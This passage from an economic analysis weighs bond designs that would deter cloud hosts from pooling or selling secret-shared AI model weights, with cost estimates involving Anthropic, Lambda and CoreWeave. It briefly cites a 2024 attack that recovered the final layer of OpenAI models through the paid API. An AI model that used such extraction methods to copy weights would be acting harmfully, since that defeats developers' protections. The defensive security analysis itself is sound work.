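If all three hosts are needed to rebuild the weights, the total locked falls by a third and the carrying cost drops from $580 million to about $390 million. But any host that fails or leaves can then stop the service until the developer hands out new shares.

The heavier cryptography could easily cost more than the $190 million it saves. At Anthropic's cost ratio, serving customers for four months costs about $3.3 billion, so a 6% increase would cancel the saving. Running a model on shares is likely to add much more than 6% under any threshold. If it only doubled the serving cost, the extra computing would cost almost six times as much as the bond.

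### Splitting only the final layers

That overhead is the main reason to split only part of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The developer could split the last few layers among the hosts and give each host an ordinary copy of the rest, so that only the last few would need the slow computation.

The bond could also shrink, because a buyer would pay no more for the missing layers than it would cost to train replacements. If training them costs $50 million, a coalition bond of $160 million is enough to stop hosts from pooling their shares of those layers, and the carrying cost falls to $29 million.

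But a single host could sell the layers it holds in full, perhaps for as much as $950 million, and the bond for pooling shares doesn't cover that sale. The last layer may also be easy to copy. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's ordinary paid service for less than $20.

### Covering only the newest model

A developer could require a bond only for its newest model and stop covering each model on the day it releases a successor. This would shorten the covered period from a year to about four months and the cheapest tail to about ten and a half months, and it would reduce the carrying cost to about $400 million.

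Hosts could then wait a day and sell the old model without risking a bond. The old model's price would depend on how much better the successor is. After a release like GPT-6.2, the older weights might be worth nearly as much as before. Six months later, free models would have mostly caught up, so extending the covered period by six months would remove much of this weakness, but also most of the saving.

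### A bond that shrinks over time

The weights lose value as better models appear, so the bond could shrink at the same rate. It has to start larger than a fixed bond, because proof usually arrives after some of the money has gone back to the hosts. If the value of the weights halves every h months from release, the coalition bond that just deters a sale at any time is

coalition bond = (value of the weights at the time) / q × (1 + m/h)

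With q at 0.5, m at 12 months and h at six months, the bond is six times the current value of the weights. It starts at $6 billion and halves every six months. The carrying cost for all three hosts is about $325 million, a little over half the carrying cost of the fixed bond.

Each host has to put up $3 billion at the start, nearly twice as much as for the fixed bond. The schedule is also risky if the weights lose value more slowly than it assumes. If the value halves only once a year, the hosts could sell the weights after six months for about $710 million, while their expected loss would be only $500 million.

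### Credit for future business

Franchise value reduces the bond needed, and the carrying cost falls in proportion. In the $1 billion case, $1 billion of franchise value would halve the cost to $290 million. Contracts with the developer count toward this value. Lambda's deal with Anthropic, for example, is worth about $41.3 billion and runs into 2034. If 5% of that were profit, losing the contract would cost Lambda about $2 billion. With an even chance of exposure, the expected loss alone would match the theft price, so Lambda would need no bond even if its partner had nothing to lose.

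Anthropic can end its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only in limited cases, mainly when the other side commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, so a contract should state that a proven sale of a share is such a breach.

Contract revenue is also a poor measure of what a heavily indebted host has to lose. In the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave made $207 million from its operations and paid $846 million in net interest, Protos reports. When interest takes all the profit from a contract, shareholders lose little if the contract ends. CoreWeave's stock fell 48% between 13 October and late November. A developer that had counted on CoreWeave's franchise value would have needed a larger bond from the company just when the money for it was most expensive.

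The threat to cancel may not be credible either. Anthropic is already short of computing, so dropping a host that provides billions of dollars' worth a year would also cost Anthropic sales. Taking a forfeited bond costs the developer nothing, so the threat to take it is more credible.
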